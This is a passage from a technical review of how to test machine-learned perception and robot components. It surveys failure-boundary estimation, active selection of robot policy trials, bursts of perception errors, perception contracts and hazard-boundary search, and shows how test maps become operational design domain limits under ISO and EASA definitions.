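| Explore and refine | 0.185 | 19% |
| Explore and sample | 0.101 | 32% |
| Refine and sample | 0.248 | 44% |
| All three | 0.036 | 30% |

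Boundary refinement alone was nearly useless because it tends to trace the edge of the first square it finds and never searches for the second.

Exploration alone was almost as accurate as all three rules together and classified slightly more of the domain correctly (97.95% against 97.77%). The other two rules mainly helped find failures, and more likely ones, which engineers need in order to fix the network.

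The difference between 0.044 and 0.036 is probably too small to mean much. Exploration with 90 tests also beat the regular grid with 999 on the same problem, which suggests that the error depends a good deal on where tests happen to fall relative to the squares' edges.

### A boundary at one half

The method searches for the line where the failure probability is 0.5. This threshold suits a detector whose output is always the same for a given glide slope and distance. Such a detector either passes or fails at each condition, so any threshold between 0 and 1 gives the same line.

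The formula for the overall failure probability doesn't suit a map in which weather, time of day and the choice of runway vary at random. In the earlier example of mixed day and night driving, the hypothetical camera fails in about 2% of runs, but it doesn't fail more than half the time in either condition, so the formula would return zero.

For random outcomes, Moss and colleagues use a second formula that works with the observed results:

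failure probability ≈ Σ (w(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)) yᵢ / Σ (w(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ))

Here yᵢ is 1 if test i failed, and q(xᵢ) is the probability density with which the rule picked that condition. Dividing by q corrects for the rule's preference for trouble spots. For q to exist, the rules must draw conditions at random in proportion to the conditions' scores instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

One experiment applied the method to a simulated agent that has to find its position before it stops. In a version where the agent failed about 4 times in 10,000, around 9% of the method's tests produced a failure, and the method's estimate varied less than plain sampling's even though it used fewer runs. In a version where the agent failed 15% of the time, plain sampling estimated the failure rate about as well as the method did.

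This second formula corrects the total but not the choice of tests. For the invented camera at 15 m/s, boundary refinement would concentrate tests at 1 lux, where half the runs fail. But with a required level of 0.99, the limit is at about 810 lux, where the slope F(1 − F) is 25 times lower than at its peak.

A tester could easily replace the slope with a rule that includes the required level, such as the straddle rule. The surrogate would also need replacing, because its published formulas have no noise term and so treat a single detection as close to proof that the network always succeeds at that condition. For a required level of 0.99, the binomial model from smoothed model checking is a better choice.

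The kernel settings are another weak point. Moss and colleagues fixed both λ and σ at about 0.9, with one length scale for both axes. They say testers can optimise the settings for each problem, but they did not do so here. Fixing the settings avoids fitting a misleading length scale to the first few results, but nothing suggests that glide slope and distance should share the same length scale.

The total is also very sensitive to the assumed distribution of approaches. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the detector missed the runway whenever the glide slope exceeded 4.26 degrees and at no other time:

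| Standard deviation of glide slopes | Overall failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0.4 degrees | 0.0008 |
| 0.5 degrees | 0.0058 |
| 0.6 degrees | 0.018 |

The map is the same in each row. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate depends heavily on the operational profile and recommend learning the profile from recorded flights. Without that step, the estimate would be hard to use, but engineers could still use the map to see where the network fails.

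The total would be simple to check directly in a simulator. If the estimate is right, 10,000 images drawn from the profile would contain about 58 failures, enough to confirm it to within about 25%. Moss and colleagues compared their method with plain sampling only on problems with known or easily simulated answers. They propose flying some of the safer approaches and comparing the results with the simulator's.

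Even so, they reported that the work was supplementing the usual procedures for aviation software in the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. A later Chinese study of a learned avoidance system for aircraft, *基于贝叶斯优化的机载智能避让系统安全性评估* ("Safety assessment of an airborne intelligent avoidance system based on Bayesian optimisation"), also reports that its method found more detailed failure boundaries with few runs than uniform or plain random sampling did.

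### Robots, where each trial takes a person's time

In robotics, a policy is the program that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. Testing a policy on a real arm is slow. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a success rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7 takes about 356 trials per policy, at 5% significance and 80% power. Twenty successes in twenty trials support only a success rate of at least 83%. Trials that share an operator or a set-up may also be correlated, and would then provide less information than the same number of independent trials.

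Stopping as soon as the answer is clear can save trials. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, compare two policies this way and need up to 70% fewer trials than with a fixed-size batch. They also found that scoring how far the robot got separates policies faster than recording success or failure, much as margins do for a detector. But their method sets the number of trials, not the conditions, and it shows which policy is better overall.

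Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, choose what to test. Their map has a cell for each combination of policy and task, such as one policy closing a drawer. Unlike speeds or light levels, tasks have no natural order, so the surrogate estimates their similarity from their written descriptions. A result on one task then informs the predictions for related tasks.

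The surrogate is a mixture density network, a neural network that predicts a mixture of several bell curves instead of a single one. This suits robot results, which often cluster at complete failure and complete success. The acquisition rule favours trials that should be informative and take little effort. Repeating a task only requires resetting the scene, while switching tasks means rearranging objects or even changing robots.

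Suppose repeating a task takes one minute and switching to a new one takes ten. A trial on the new task then has to be ten times as informative as a repeat to provide as much information per minute. A rule that ignores this difference in time would switch whenever the new task was even slightly more informative.

Anwar and colleagues replayed existing evaluation results instead of running new trials. The results came from two families of robot policies, HAMSTER and OpenVLA, and from MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks. Choosing trials actively clearly reduced the effort needed to estimate each policy's average performance on each task, but it was only marginally better than choosing at random for estimating the full distribution of results.

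### Three factors, three tasks and 2,331 trials

Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, come closer to a map over operating conditions. They fine-tuned π₀, a pretrained model that controls robots from images and instructions, for three tasks on one arm: picking up a blue block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a green block inside.

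They varied three factors:

- the object's position, on an 11 × 11 grid of the table, of which the arm could reach 86 to 93 positions
- the height of the table, at 1, 2 or 3 inches above a reference level
- the position of the camera that films the scene, at the back, at the right or in between

The training demonstrations covered only half of the table, two of the heights and two of the camera positions, so a large part of the map was outside the training data. Lighting and everything else stayed the same.

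The team then tested every reachable combination once, in 2,331 trials of about a minute each, or roughly 39 hours in total. An operator scored each trial by how far the robot got. On the 0-to-3 scale for the cup, 0 meant complete failure, 1 meant the robot moved to within 5 centimetres of the cup, and 3 meant it set the cup upright.

These results served as the true map. Each method could look up 100 of them, starting with 30 random ones, and had to predict the rest. The comparison covered six pairings of surrogate and acquisition rule, with random choice as the baseline. The surrogates included Gaussian processes, the mixture density network, and a deep ensemble of four neural networks trained from different starting points, which uses disagreement among the networks as its measure of uncertainty.

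Two of the acquisition rules were the largest-variance rule and one that minimises the average variance over the whole map. The other two score tests by the information they are expected to provide. Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, looks for conditions where plausible versions of the surrogate give different predictions, each with low uncertainty. If all the versions give equally uncertain predictions, the cause is probably noise, and a test there would provide little information. Expected predictive information gain scores a test by how much its result is expected to reveal about the result at another, randomly chosen condition.

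Most active methods matched or beat random choice, which Liao and colleagues call a strong baseline. Active methods typically reached random choice's lowest average error with 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100. They saved 50 to 65 trials when scored by the likelihood of the true results under the surrogate's predictions, a measure that also rewards well-calibrated uncertainty. Their results also varied less between repeats, which helps a tester who will run the evaluation only once.

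The deep ensemble with BALD was the best pairing overall. With a Gaussian process, the two variance rules did well on average error but less well on likelihood. The Gaussian process learned faster when the team set a minimum noise level, because an operator's scores are not perfectly consistent. This inconsistency is probably also why the average error levelled off above zero for all methods.

The surrogates predicted the policy's average scores accurately for both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The object's position affected the score most, followed by the camera and then the table height, though this ranking depends on how far the team moved each one. Changing the camera and the table together lowered the score by about as much as the two separate drops added together. If that holds for other policies, testers could predict many combinations from trials that change one factor at a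 time.

Random choice probably did well because there were only three factors and a few hundred combinations, of which 100 random trials cover about an eighth. In a problem this small, most of the benefit comes from fitting a surrogate at all, which a tester can also do with random trials. Liao and colleagues expect active testing to help more when there are more factors and wider ranges, but they have not tested this.

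The replay also leaves out the time a real evaluation would spend changing the table height. An acquisition rule may select a low table, then a high one, then a low one again. If each extra change took five minutes, six of them would cancel the time saved by skipping 30 one-minute trials. A tester could group trials by table height or use a cost-aware rule like that of Anwar and colleagues.

Both robot studies estimate performance across the whole range of conditions and set no required level of performance. A mean score of 2.4 out of 3 could come from a robot that nearly always drops the cup close to upright, or from one that succeeds four times in five and otherwise does nothing. To find where the success rate exceeds 0.95, a tester would have to model either success directly or the full distribution of scores, and choose trials near that threshold.

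Liao and colleagues also used the map to try to improve the policy. For the cup, they added demonstrations at conditions where the surrogate predicted low scores with high confidence, and the average score rose by 0.45. Adding the same number of demonstrations at observed failures raised it by 0.61. Observed failures also worked better for the pot, so the conditions with the lowest predicted scores aren't necessarily the best places to collect training data.

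### Other ways to find a robot's weak spots

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) concentrates simulated tests near a failure boundary. The controller is a fixed script for picking up and placing objects, so the study tests the sampling method more than a learned component. The tests varied eight parameters, including the object's weight, size and friction. The first stage used 10,000 evenly spread runs for each of two robot arms. The second added 10,000 runs for one arm, in ranges where the success rate had been between 30% and 70%.

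A simple risk formula fitted to the results predicts a 50% chance of failure at a friction coefficient of about 0.56 for a half-kilogram object and 0.82 for a one-kilogram object. The second stage raised the formula's score for ranking failures above successes from 0.754 to 0.780, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

This result is weak evidence for boundary-focused testing. The second model had more data, and the two scores come from different mixes of conditions, so another 10,000 evenly spread runs might have done as well. The method also finds its ranges one parameter at a time. If a robot fails only with objects that are both heavy and slippery, averaging over all weights can hide the problem.

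Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, try to predict a policy's weaknesses without running the robot under the new conditions at all. Their method, from Google DeepMind, works as follows:

1. Take images from the start of ordinary trials and have an image generator change one factor, such as the lighting, the background or the presence of a person.
2. Have a second model check that each edited image shows the intended change.
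3. Pass the images through the policy and measure how far its internal representation of each one is from those of familiar images.
4. Flag an image as unfamiliar if this distance exceeds a threshold. The predicted success rate is the share of images not flagged.

The method sets the threshold using the policy's success rate in ordinary conditions. If the policy succeeds 65% of the time there, the method flags 35% of ordinary images.

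Majumdar and colleagues compared the predictions with over 500 real trials of two policies under twelve changed conditions. The average difference between predicted and real success rates was 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. The method correctly predicted that changing the table height would reduce success more than having a person stand nearby. In the real trials, a height change of a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made almost no difference.

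With errors of 0.10 to 0.19, the predictions are too inaccurate to check a required level of 0.95. The edited images also can't reveal problems that don't show up in camera images, such as a slippery object. The predictions are more useful before testing starts, when the tester has a long list of possible axes and can run real trials for only a few of them.

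## Linking the component's map to the safety of the whole system

The satisfaction probability a component needs depends on the rest of the vehicle. A camera that misses an obstacle in one image out of ten can be safe if the misses are scattered but dangerous if they are consecutive. The effect of an error also depends on the planner, which chooses the vehicle's path and speed, and on the controller, which operates the brakes and steering.

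### Misses that come in a row

*Persistent self-supervised learning principle* (2016) considers a robot that avoids obstacles using a camera and collides only if it misses the obstacle in 30 consecutive images. If it detects the obstacle in 95% of images and the misses are independent, the probability of a collision is 0.05³⁰, or about 10⁻³⁹. If consecutive images strongly tend to give the same result, the probability is 0.0018, or about one approach in 560.

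In a case from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker follows detected objects from image to image. It loses a stopped car after the detector misses the car in nine consecutive images, and five more misses in a row lead to a crash. Suppose two detectors each find the car in 90% of images, so they score the same on a test that only counts the images in which the car is found. The first detector's misses are independent, so a miss has a 10⁻¹³ chance of starting a run of 14 or more. The second detector, once it has missed the car, has a 90% chance of missing it again in the next image, so about a quarter of its runs of misses last for 14 images or more.

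Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) tested this in simulation in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*. They replaced the perception part of the open-source driving system Apollo with an artificial one that reported objects correctly but sometimes dropped one. The simulated car then followed another car to a red light. Detecting the leading car more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the longest dropout mattered much more, and with short dropouts the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

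Brief interruptions were more dangerous when a pedestrian crossed the road. Each time the system lost track of the pedestrian, it treated the next detection as a new object and could not estimate the pedestrian's speed. When the chance of losing track approached one half, the car failed to predict the pedestrian's path and did not brake.

Testers can account for such clusters by writing a contract that covers a whole approach, as in the invented camera example, instead of a single image. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) still analyzes individual observations but uses a more conservative safety bound, because a hazard that is hard to detect at one moment is likely to be hard to detect at the next.

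### Errors that change the vehicle's behaviour

Better perception doesn't always make a vehicle safer. When Piazzoni and colleagues placed a pedestrian in the middle of the road, errors in the pedestrian's estimated position made little difference, because a fault in the planner made the car fail even with perfect perception.

*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Hoang and Ho, 2026) compares driving decisions based on a detector at low and high image resolution. It scores each braking decision with a loss that penalises braking too little, braking unnecessarily and changing commands. On 3,376 images from the nuScenes driving dataset, the higher resolution changed the loss in only 273. In one of these, the detector found a bus that it had missed at low resolution. The bus was outside the car's path, but the system misjudged its position and braked hard.

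Across four datasets and several controllers and planners, 34–62% of the changes in perception that affected the loss made it worse. The same change could also help one planner and harm another. Hoang and Ho scored single decisions, so their results don't show how often the car would recover a moment later.

The detection rates in a map can therefore improve without the vehicle becoming any safer. One remedy is to base the contract on the errors that matter for driving. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes measuring each error by the effort the vehicle would need to avoid a collision.

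### From a system target to a required level

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a detector's required performance from an aircraft safety target. The detector looks for "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis, and the system warns the pilots if they approach one. Aviation guidance allows a failure of minor severity at most once per 1,000 flight hours on average. An earlier safety analysis divided this allowance among the system's parts, giving the detector a maximum probability of 0.0002 per taxi operation of failing to confirm a sign.

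The system examines 12 images during an approach and confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least 6. It therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in 7 or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image and misses are independent, then

Pr(no confirmation) = Σ (i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

At p = 0.1, the probability that the system fails to confirm the sign is about 0.00005, a quarter of the allowed 0.0002. It reaches 0.0002 at p ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the limit on p at 0.1, so finding the sign in 90% of images is enough for the system to confirm it in more than 99.98% of approaches.

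The result depends heavily on assuming independence. Suppose the detector misses the sign in 7.8% of images by day and 30% at night, and one approach in ten is at night. The average miss rate is still about 10%. But the system fails to confirm the sign in 3.9% of night approaches, so the overall failure probability is about 0.0039, almost 20 times the target.

A satisfaction map shows this problem if light is one of its axes. The tester can then exclude night and require a miss rate of at most 10% at every other light level, instead of on average. Misses can still cluster for reasons that aren't on the map, such as a dirty lens or a faded sign.

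Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are not independent and argues that the formula is suitable for setting requirements but not for verifying them. The formula gives a reasonable first figure for p, but a detector can meet the per-image limit and still miss the system target, so testers also need to check whole approaches. To support a failure probability below 0.0002 with 95% confidence, they need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure.

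Counting approaches instead of images leaves much less evidence. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) tests whether a performance target for a laser-based detector carries over from one set of conditions to another. Most comparisons gave a clear answer when the evaluation counted single frames, but almost none did when it counted whole sequences. The study's target limits wrong detections, and the study recommends a second target for missed objects. Pai's calculation, by contrast, covers misses but not false alarms.

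The invented camera's required level of 0.95 could come from a similar calculation. Suppose the vehicle is allowed to brake too late for at most one obstacle in 1,000, and a radar catches 98% of the obstacles that the camera reports too late. The camera can then report 5% of obstacles too late, because 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The required level can also vary across the map. If the radar catches only 90% of these obstacles in heavy rain, the camera can report only 1% too late, so its required level rises to 0.99.

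### Refining a perception contract

*Refining Perception Contracts* starts from the safety of the whole vehicle and searches for the environments in which perception is accurate enough. Its algorithm, DaRePC, learns a contract that gives a range of likely camera estimates for each true state of the aircraft. One regression predicts the centre of the range, and another sets its width so that a chosen share of the observed estimates falls within it.

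The algorithm also needs a set of starting states, a safe region for each moment of the flight, and one nominal environment in which the system is known to work. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Sample states and environments, run the real perception software on them, and fit the contract.
2. Replace the perception software with the contract, and compute every state the aircraft could reach if the estimates stayed within the range.
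3. If all these states stay in the safe region, return the contract and the current set of environments.
4. If at some moment they all lie outside the safe region, return the starting states and environments as a counterexample.
5. If only some of them leave it, split the set of starting states, remove environments with large perception errors, and return to step 1 with the remaining environments.

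A theorem guarantees that the algorithm stops under certain assumptions. As the set of environments shrinks towards the nominal one, the contract must narrow to the software's actual output there, and the computed states to a single flight path. The system must also be safe or unsafe by a clear margin, because a path that just touches the edge of the safe region could keep the algorithm splitting forever. The theorem doesn't guarantee a useful result, since the final set may contain little more than the nominal environment.

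The main test was a simulated aircraft landing. A neural network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The environment had two parameters, the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. At least 90% of estimates were supposed to satisfy the contract. After 12 rounds of refinement, the algorithm found a set of environments in which the computed states stayed in the safe region and 92.4% of 40,000 sampled estimates satisfied the contract.

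The set had a complicated shape. The algorithm removed many environments with very dim or very bright ambient light, and some with nearly normal brightness where glare from the sun hid the runway. At the same sun angles, perception was reliable in dimmer ambient light, because the sun made up for the dimness. Separate limits on each parameter could not describe this shape.

The aircraft stayed in the safe region in all 30 random simulated landings within the final set, but left it in 8 of 10 landings outside the set. With a wider range of starting positions, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulations from it were unsafe. A second case study, with a drone flying through gates, had a target of only 70% because its perception was less reliable. All 20 simulated flights inside the final set were safe, and 19 of 20 outside it were unsafe.

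A separate test examined the assumption that the contract narrows as the environments shrink. It used 80,000 samples and a target of 85%:

| Rounds of refinement | Samples left | Estimates that satisfied the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80,000 | 85.9% |
| 3 | 71,215 | 87.5% |
| 6 | 62,638 | 89.1% |

The contract became narrower each time and still contained the software's output in the nominal environment, as the assumption requires, but three steps can't prove that it would keep narrowing to a single value. The rising percentages are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the algorithm fits each contract to the same samples that it then counts. The formula it uses to bound the true rate strictly requires a contract fixed before sampling. Counting fresh samples after fitting each contract would meet that requirement.

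A larger gap lies between the proof and the real software. The proof shows that the aircraft is safe if every estimate satisfies the contract, but in the 30 safe landings, only 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates did, an average of about 14 violations per landing. The proof doesn't cover a landing with even one violation, so the evidence for those landings is the simulations. Thirty successes out of thirty support a success rate of at least 90%, at 95% confidence.

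Later work uses similar bounds while the vehicle is moving. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* reverses the contract by computing which true states are possible given the camera's estimate, then has the controller act on the riskiest one. In 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had been unsafe, this kept the car safe in 33 and made trips only 2.8% longer on average. The paper links the other 12 to perception errors outside the learned range.

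*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) also uses a set of possible states that contains the true state with a chosen probability. A "shield" then allows only actions that are acceptable in every state in the set. The probability applies to each observation separately. At 95%, the set would miss the true state in about five observations on a journey of 100, and these misses could again come in a row.

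### Searching for the hazard boundary

*Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) looks for the component errors that would make a vehicle unsafe, whichever network produces them. Its method, MLCSHE, makes up the detector's output instead of running the detector, feeds that output to the rest of the driving system, and simulates what the car does.

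MLCSHE is an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly selects the best candidates from a population, combines them and alters them at random. It keeps one population of scenarios and another of detector outputs. Each simulation pairs a scenario with an output, and each scenario or output gets the score of its best pairing. This split makes a space with many dimensions easier to search.

The score measures how close a pairing is to a chosen probability of danger, q. MLCSHE looks at the pairings it has already simulated nearby, counts how many were unsafe, and computes a confidence interval from L to U for the unsafe share. The score, or fitness, is

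fitness = max(|U − q|, |L − q|) / max(q, 1 − q)

and lower is better. With q = 0.05, an interval from 0.05 to 0.15 scores 0.105, and one from 0.4 to 0.6 scores 0.579. A pairing with few simulated neighbours has a wide interval and therefore a poor score, so the search has reason to add simulations around promising pairings.

Sharifi and colleagues tested the method on Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. A run was unsafe if the car came within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front. Seven parameters described the scenario, and 22 described the paths of up to two detected objects, which could be entirely fictitious. They set q to 0.1 and gave each method 1,300 simulations of about five minutes each. The table shows how many clearly different pairings each method found near the boundary, averaged over ten repeats:

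| Highest fitness that counts as near | Random search | Standard genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 18.8 | 57.5 |
| 0.20 | 17.0 | 29.8 | 101.6 |

"Clearly different" here means at least 0.2 apart on a distance scale from 0 to 1. The standard genetic algorithm evolves whole pairings in a single population. It did better at the strictest limit because it concentrated on a few areas, while MLCSHE found more varied pairings at the looser limits.

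No method found a pairing with a fitness below 0.01. When q = 0.1, a fitness that low would require an interval of about ±0.009, which takes roughly 4,300 simulated neighbours, more than three times the whole budget.

The loosest limit, 0.20, is too loose to be informative because a pairing deep inside the safe region can count as near the boundary. If every neighbour of a pairing is safe, the pairing's fitness approaches 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11 as neighbours accumulate, and with 95% intervals, ten safe neighbours are enough to bring it below 0.20. The limits of 0.05 and 0.10 give better evidence, and at those limits MLCSHE found two to three times as many pairings as the genetic algorithm.

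The results don't depend on a particular detector, so they remain useful after engineers retrain it, as long as the rest of the vehicle stays the same. However, some of the dangerous outputs may never occur in practice. *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Sharifi, 2024) adds a monitor that forecasts safety violations while the vehicle is running, so that the vehicle can switch to a fallback in time. The monitor was tested in simulation on a taxiing aircraft and a driving system.

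### How the results compare with a satisfaction map

The three methods answer different questions:

| | Satisfaction map | DaRePC | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Operating conditions | Environments and starting states | Scenarios and made-up detector outputs |
| Result | Probability of meeting the contract at each condition | Environments and an error bound that keep the vehicle safe, or a counterexample | Examples near a chosen probability of danger |
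| What is proved | Nothing about a particular camera without assumptions such as a suitable kernel | Safety in the mathematical model if every estimate satisfies the bound | Nothing |
| What comes from samples | The whole map | How often estimates satisfy the bound | Whether each pairing is safe |

MLCSHE's unsafe share describes a neighbourhood of pairings that the search created, not the behaviour of a real camera, so it is not the same as one minus the satisfaction probability. If 10% of the pairings in a neighbourhood are unsafe, the camera's failure rate could still be close to zero, because the camera may never produce the outputs in those pairings.

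MLCSHE or DaRePC can show which errors endanger the vehicle, and engineers can write a contract that excludes those errors. A satisfaction map then shows how often the real camera meets that contract in each condition. The landing study does a rough version of this by reporting the share of estimates within the bound for each small range of light and sun angle. But those shares count estimates individually, so two environments with the same share can differ in how often violations occur in a row. Making each run a complete landing would capture that difference but would require many more simulated images per result.

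## Turning the map into limits on use

A map of probabilities is not yet an instruction that a driver or a vehicle's software can follow. To get one, the tester starts from the qualifying conditions, which are those where the lower confidence bound on the satisfaction probability exceeds the required level. With 95% confidence in each condition separately, and the same surrogate as before (the right mean and a standard deviation of 0.2), the invented camera's limit moves from l ≥ 0.18 + 0.125v to

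l ≥ 0.59 + 0.125v

At 20 m/s, the camera now needs about 1,240 lux instead of 480. The qualifying conditions cover 31% of the operating domain, although the camera is actually good enough in 41% of it.

The limit in this example is a straight line. A real map usually gives a region with irregular edges, and the tester has to replace it with a shape simple enough to write down and apply.

### Boxes, polytopes and free-form regions

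A box gives each parameter its own range. A box that spans the whole qualifying region, here from 5 to 27 m/s and from 17 to 10,000 lux, is twice as large as the region. In the fastest, darkest corner of this box, the invented camera meets its contract in only about 40% of runs.

A safe box must lie entirely inside the region. The largest one allows speeds up to 16 m/s in at least 400 lux and keeps only half of the usable area. It excludes driving at 10 m/s in 100 lux and at 25 m/s in full daylight, although both are inside the region.

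Several boxes keep more of the region than one box does. For a triangular region like this one, n well-placed boxes keep n/(n + 1) of the area, so three keep three quarters and nine keep 90%. Kaakai and colleagues describe a similar idea from the car industry, "micro-ODDs", which divide an ODD into parts, each with its own bounds and validation tests.

A polytope is a region with straight edges, or flat faces if there are more than two axes. One sloping edge fits the invented camera's limit exactly. If the real boundary bulges outwards, a polytope inside it leaves out the good conditions between its edges and the curve. If the boundary bends inwards, a polytope with a straight edge there can include bad conditions.

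Holes cause the same problem. If the exposure flaw around 15 m/s and 320 lux were real, the convex hull of the good conditions, the smallest convex polytope that contains them, would also contain the flaw. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to join several convex polytopes that don't overlap. Surrounding one rectangular hole takes up to four polytopes.

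A free-form region keeps the surrogate itself, or a fine lookup table made from it. It loses almost no usable area, but it is hard for people to review, and a carelessly built table can admit bad conditions. Suppose a table on a 20 × 20 grid accepts a whole cell because the probability at its centre just reaches 0.95. For the invented camera, the probability in the cell's worst corner is then 0.933, so the tester should check the corners as well. The surrogate may also show small islands of good conditions that rest on a few lucky runs, and it is sensible to drop any island with no tests inside it.

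Whichever shape the tester chooses, they should draw the fresh runs that check the region from that shape, not from the patch it replaced.

### Allowing for measurement error

The limits so far refer to the true speed and light level, but a vehicle only has its sensors' readings. At 20 m/s, the invented camera's true limit is l ≥ 2.68. Suppose the speed reading can be off by 1 m/s and the light reading by 0.2, a factor of 1.6 in lux. The true speed could then be 21 m/s, and the true light level could be 0.2 below the reading, so the reading must satisfy

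l ≥ 0.18 + 0.125 × 21 + 0.2 ≈ 3.0

or about 1,000 lux instead of 480.

The same calculation works for any straight edge. If the edge is Σ aₖxₖ ≤ b and the reading of parameter k can be off by up to eₖ, the readings must satisfy

Σ aₖxₖ ≤ b − Σ |aₖ| eₖ

so the edge simply moves inwards by a fixed amount. With a free-form region, the software has to check every condition that the readings could represent.

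This allowance assumes that both errors are at their worst at once. If they are independent and follow bell curves, with 95% ranges of ±1 m/s and ±0.2, an allowance of 0.20 instead of 0.325 is enough for 95% confidence at a given reading. The limit at 20 m/s is then about 760 lux. The smaller allowance suits only random errors. It does not cover a persistent error, such as when a street lamp shines straight onto the light sensor and makes a dark road look bright for as long as the vehicle stands there.

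Testers can avoid a separate allowance for sensor error by using the vehicle's own readings as the axes of the map, because the errors then become part of the random variation between runs. But the map then depends on the mix of true conditions behind each reading, and that mix has to be the same in the tests as in use.

Combining the allowances for the surrogate's uncertainty and for the worst sensor errors gives l ≥ 0.92 + 0.125v. For a human driver, the tester could turn this into three boxes:

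| Light reading | Highest speed reading |
|---|---|
| Below 150 lux | Do not use |
| 150 to 650 lux | 10 m/s |
| 650 to 2,700 lux | 15 m/s |
| 2,700 to 6,300 lux | 20 m/s |

The tests stopped at 10,000 lux and a reading can be too low by a factor of 1.6, so the table stops at 6,300 lux. Nobody has tested the camera above 10,000 lux, though nothing suggests that it fails there. Speeds below 5 m/s also need their own tests, since every trip includes them.

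### The undecided zone in use

Before allowance for sensor errors, the undecided zone at 20 m/s runs from about 190 to 1,240 lux. The undecided zone covers 20% of the whole operating domain, and the camera is in fact good enough in about half of that zone.

The simplest choice is to exclude the zone. How much this limits the vehicle's use depends on how often it would meet those conditions, which a distribution like Wiesbrock's can estimate. If hardly anyone drives at 20 m/s in twilight, more testing there would have little value.

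Further tests shrink the zone, but with diminishing returns. Halving the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.1 takes about four times as many runs near the boundary. Doing so lowers the limit at 20 m/s from 1,240 to 770 lux and raises the qualifying share of the domain from 31% to 36%. Perfect knowledge would raise that share only to 41%.

A third option is to allow use with restrictions. A restriction helps only if it raises the satisfaction probability or lowers the level that the camera has to reach:

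- Slowing down raises the probability. At 500 lux, 20 m/s is in the undecided zone, but 16 m/s qualifies.
- A second sensor can lower the required level. The figure of 0.95 came from a radar that catches 98% of the obstacles the camera reports too late. If the radar catches 99% of them on dry roads, the camera needs only 0.90, and at 20 m/s its lower bound reaches that at about 440 lux. The vehicle then also has to check that the road is dry and the radar works.

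An instruction to "take extra care" does neither, unless it leads the driver to slow down.

### How ISO and EASA define an ODD

The permitted region is closely related to the ODD, but the official definitions don't mention a satisfaction probability. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) specifies how to describe an ODD for automated road vehicles. The ODD consists of the static and dynamic conditions for which the developers designed the driving system. The standard mainly covers vehicles that drive themselves only in some conditions. The ODD of a vehicle that can drive itself anywhere has no limits.

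ISO distinguishes the ODD from two related sets of conditions. The "target operational domain" covers the conditions where the vehicle is supposed to work, and the "current operational domain" covers the conditions around it at this moment. A city's streets may include conditions that the ODD leaves out, such as heavy snow. The vehicle then needs ways to reduce the risk, including a fallback manoeuvre when it leaves its ODD. ISO also asks for the ODD to have an objective boundary, so that two readers of the definition agree on whether a condition is inside it.

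The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the term "ODD" to a single learned part instead of a whole vehicle. Its 2024 concept paper, as quoted in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which the part "is specifically designed to function as intended". The conditions for the whole aircraft form a separate "operational domain", and Christensen and colleagues cite an objective for developers to trace the parameters of one to the other. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) turns this guidance into a step-by-step process. For a collision-avoidance system, the process produced a more detailed ODD than earlier ones for the same task.

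EASA (2026) has since proposed a new issue of the concept paper, with comments due by August 12. It extends the guidance to "advanced automation", where the human user may be elsewhere, so there may be nobody on board to notice that fog has come in.

A map of one camera therefore fits EASA's use of the term "ODD" directly. Under ISO's use, the map is one input among several, because the vehicle's ODD has to lie inside the permitted region of every component the vehicle relies on, unless another component covers the conditions outside that region.

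Because both definitions describe what developers designed for, a team can write an ODD before the first test. Suppose the invented camera's team declares speeds of 5 to 20 m/s in 1,000 to 10,000 lux. Before any allowance for sensor errors, the map affects this declaration in three ways:

- It confirms the declared range up to 19 m/s.
- It narrows the range above that. The team can lower the top speed to 19 m/s or require 1,240 lux at 20 m/s.
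- It supports an extension at low speeds, since 70 lux is enough at 10 m/s.

The extension was possible only because the testers had made runs outside the declared range. ISO calls for such tests for another reason, to make sure nobody misuses the system where it isn't meant to work.

### Deriving an ODD from recorded data

Sometimes nobody can write the ODD in advance, because the parameters depend on each other in ways that experts can't list. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, derive it from records of past operation. Each recorded condition xᵢ becomes an anchor with a smooth hill around it:

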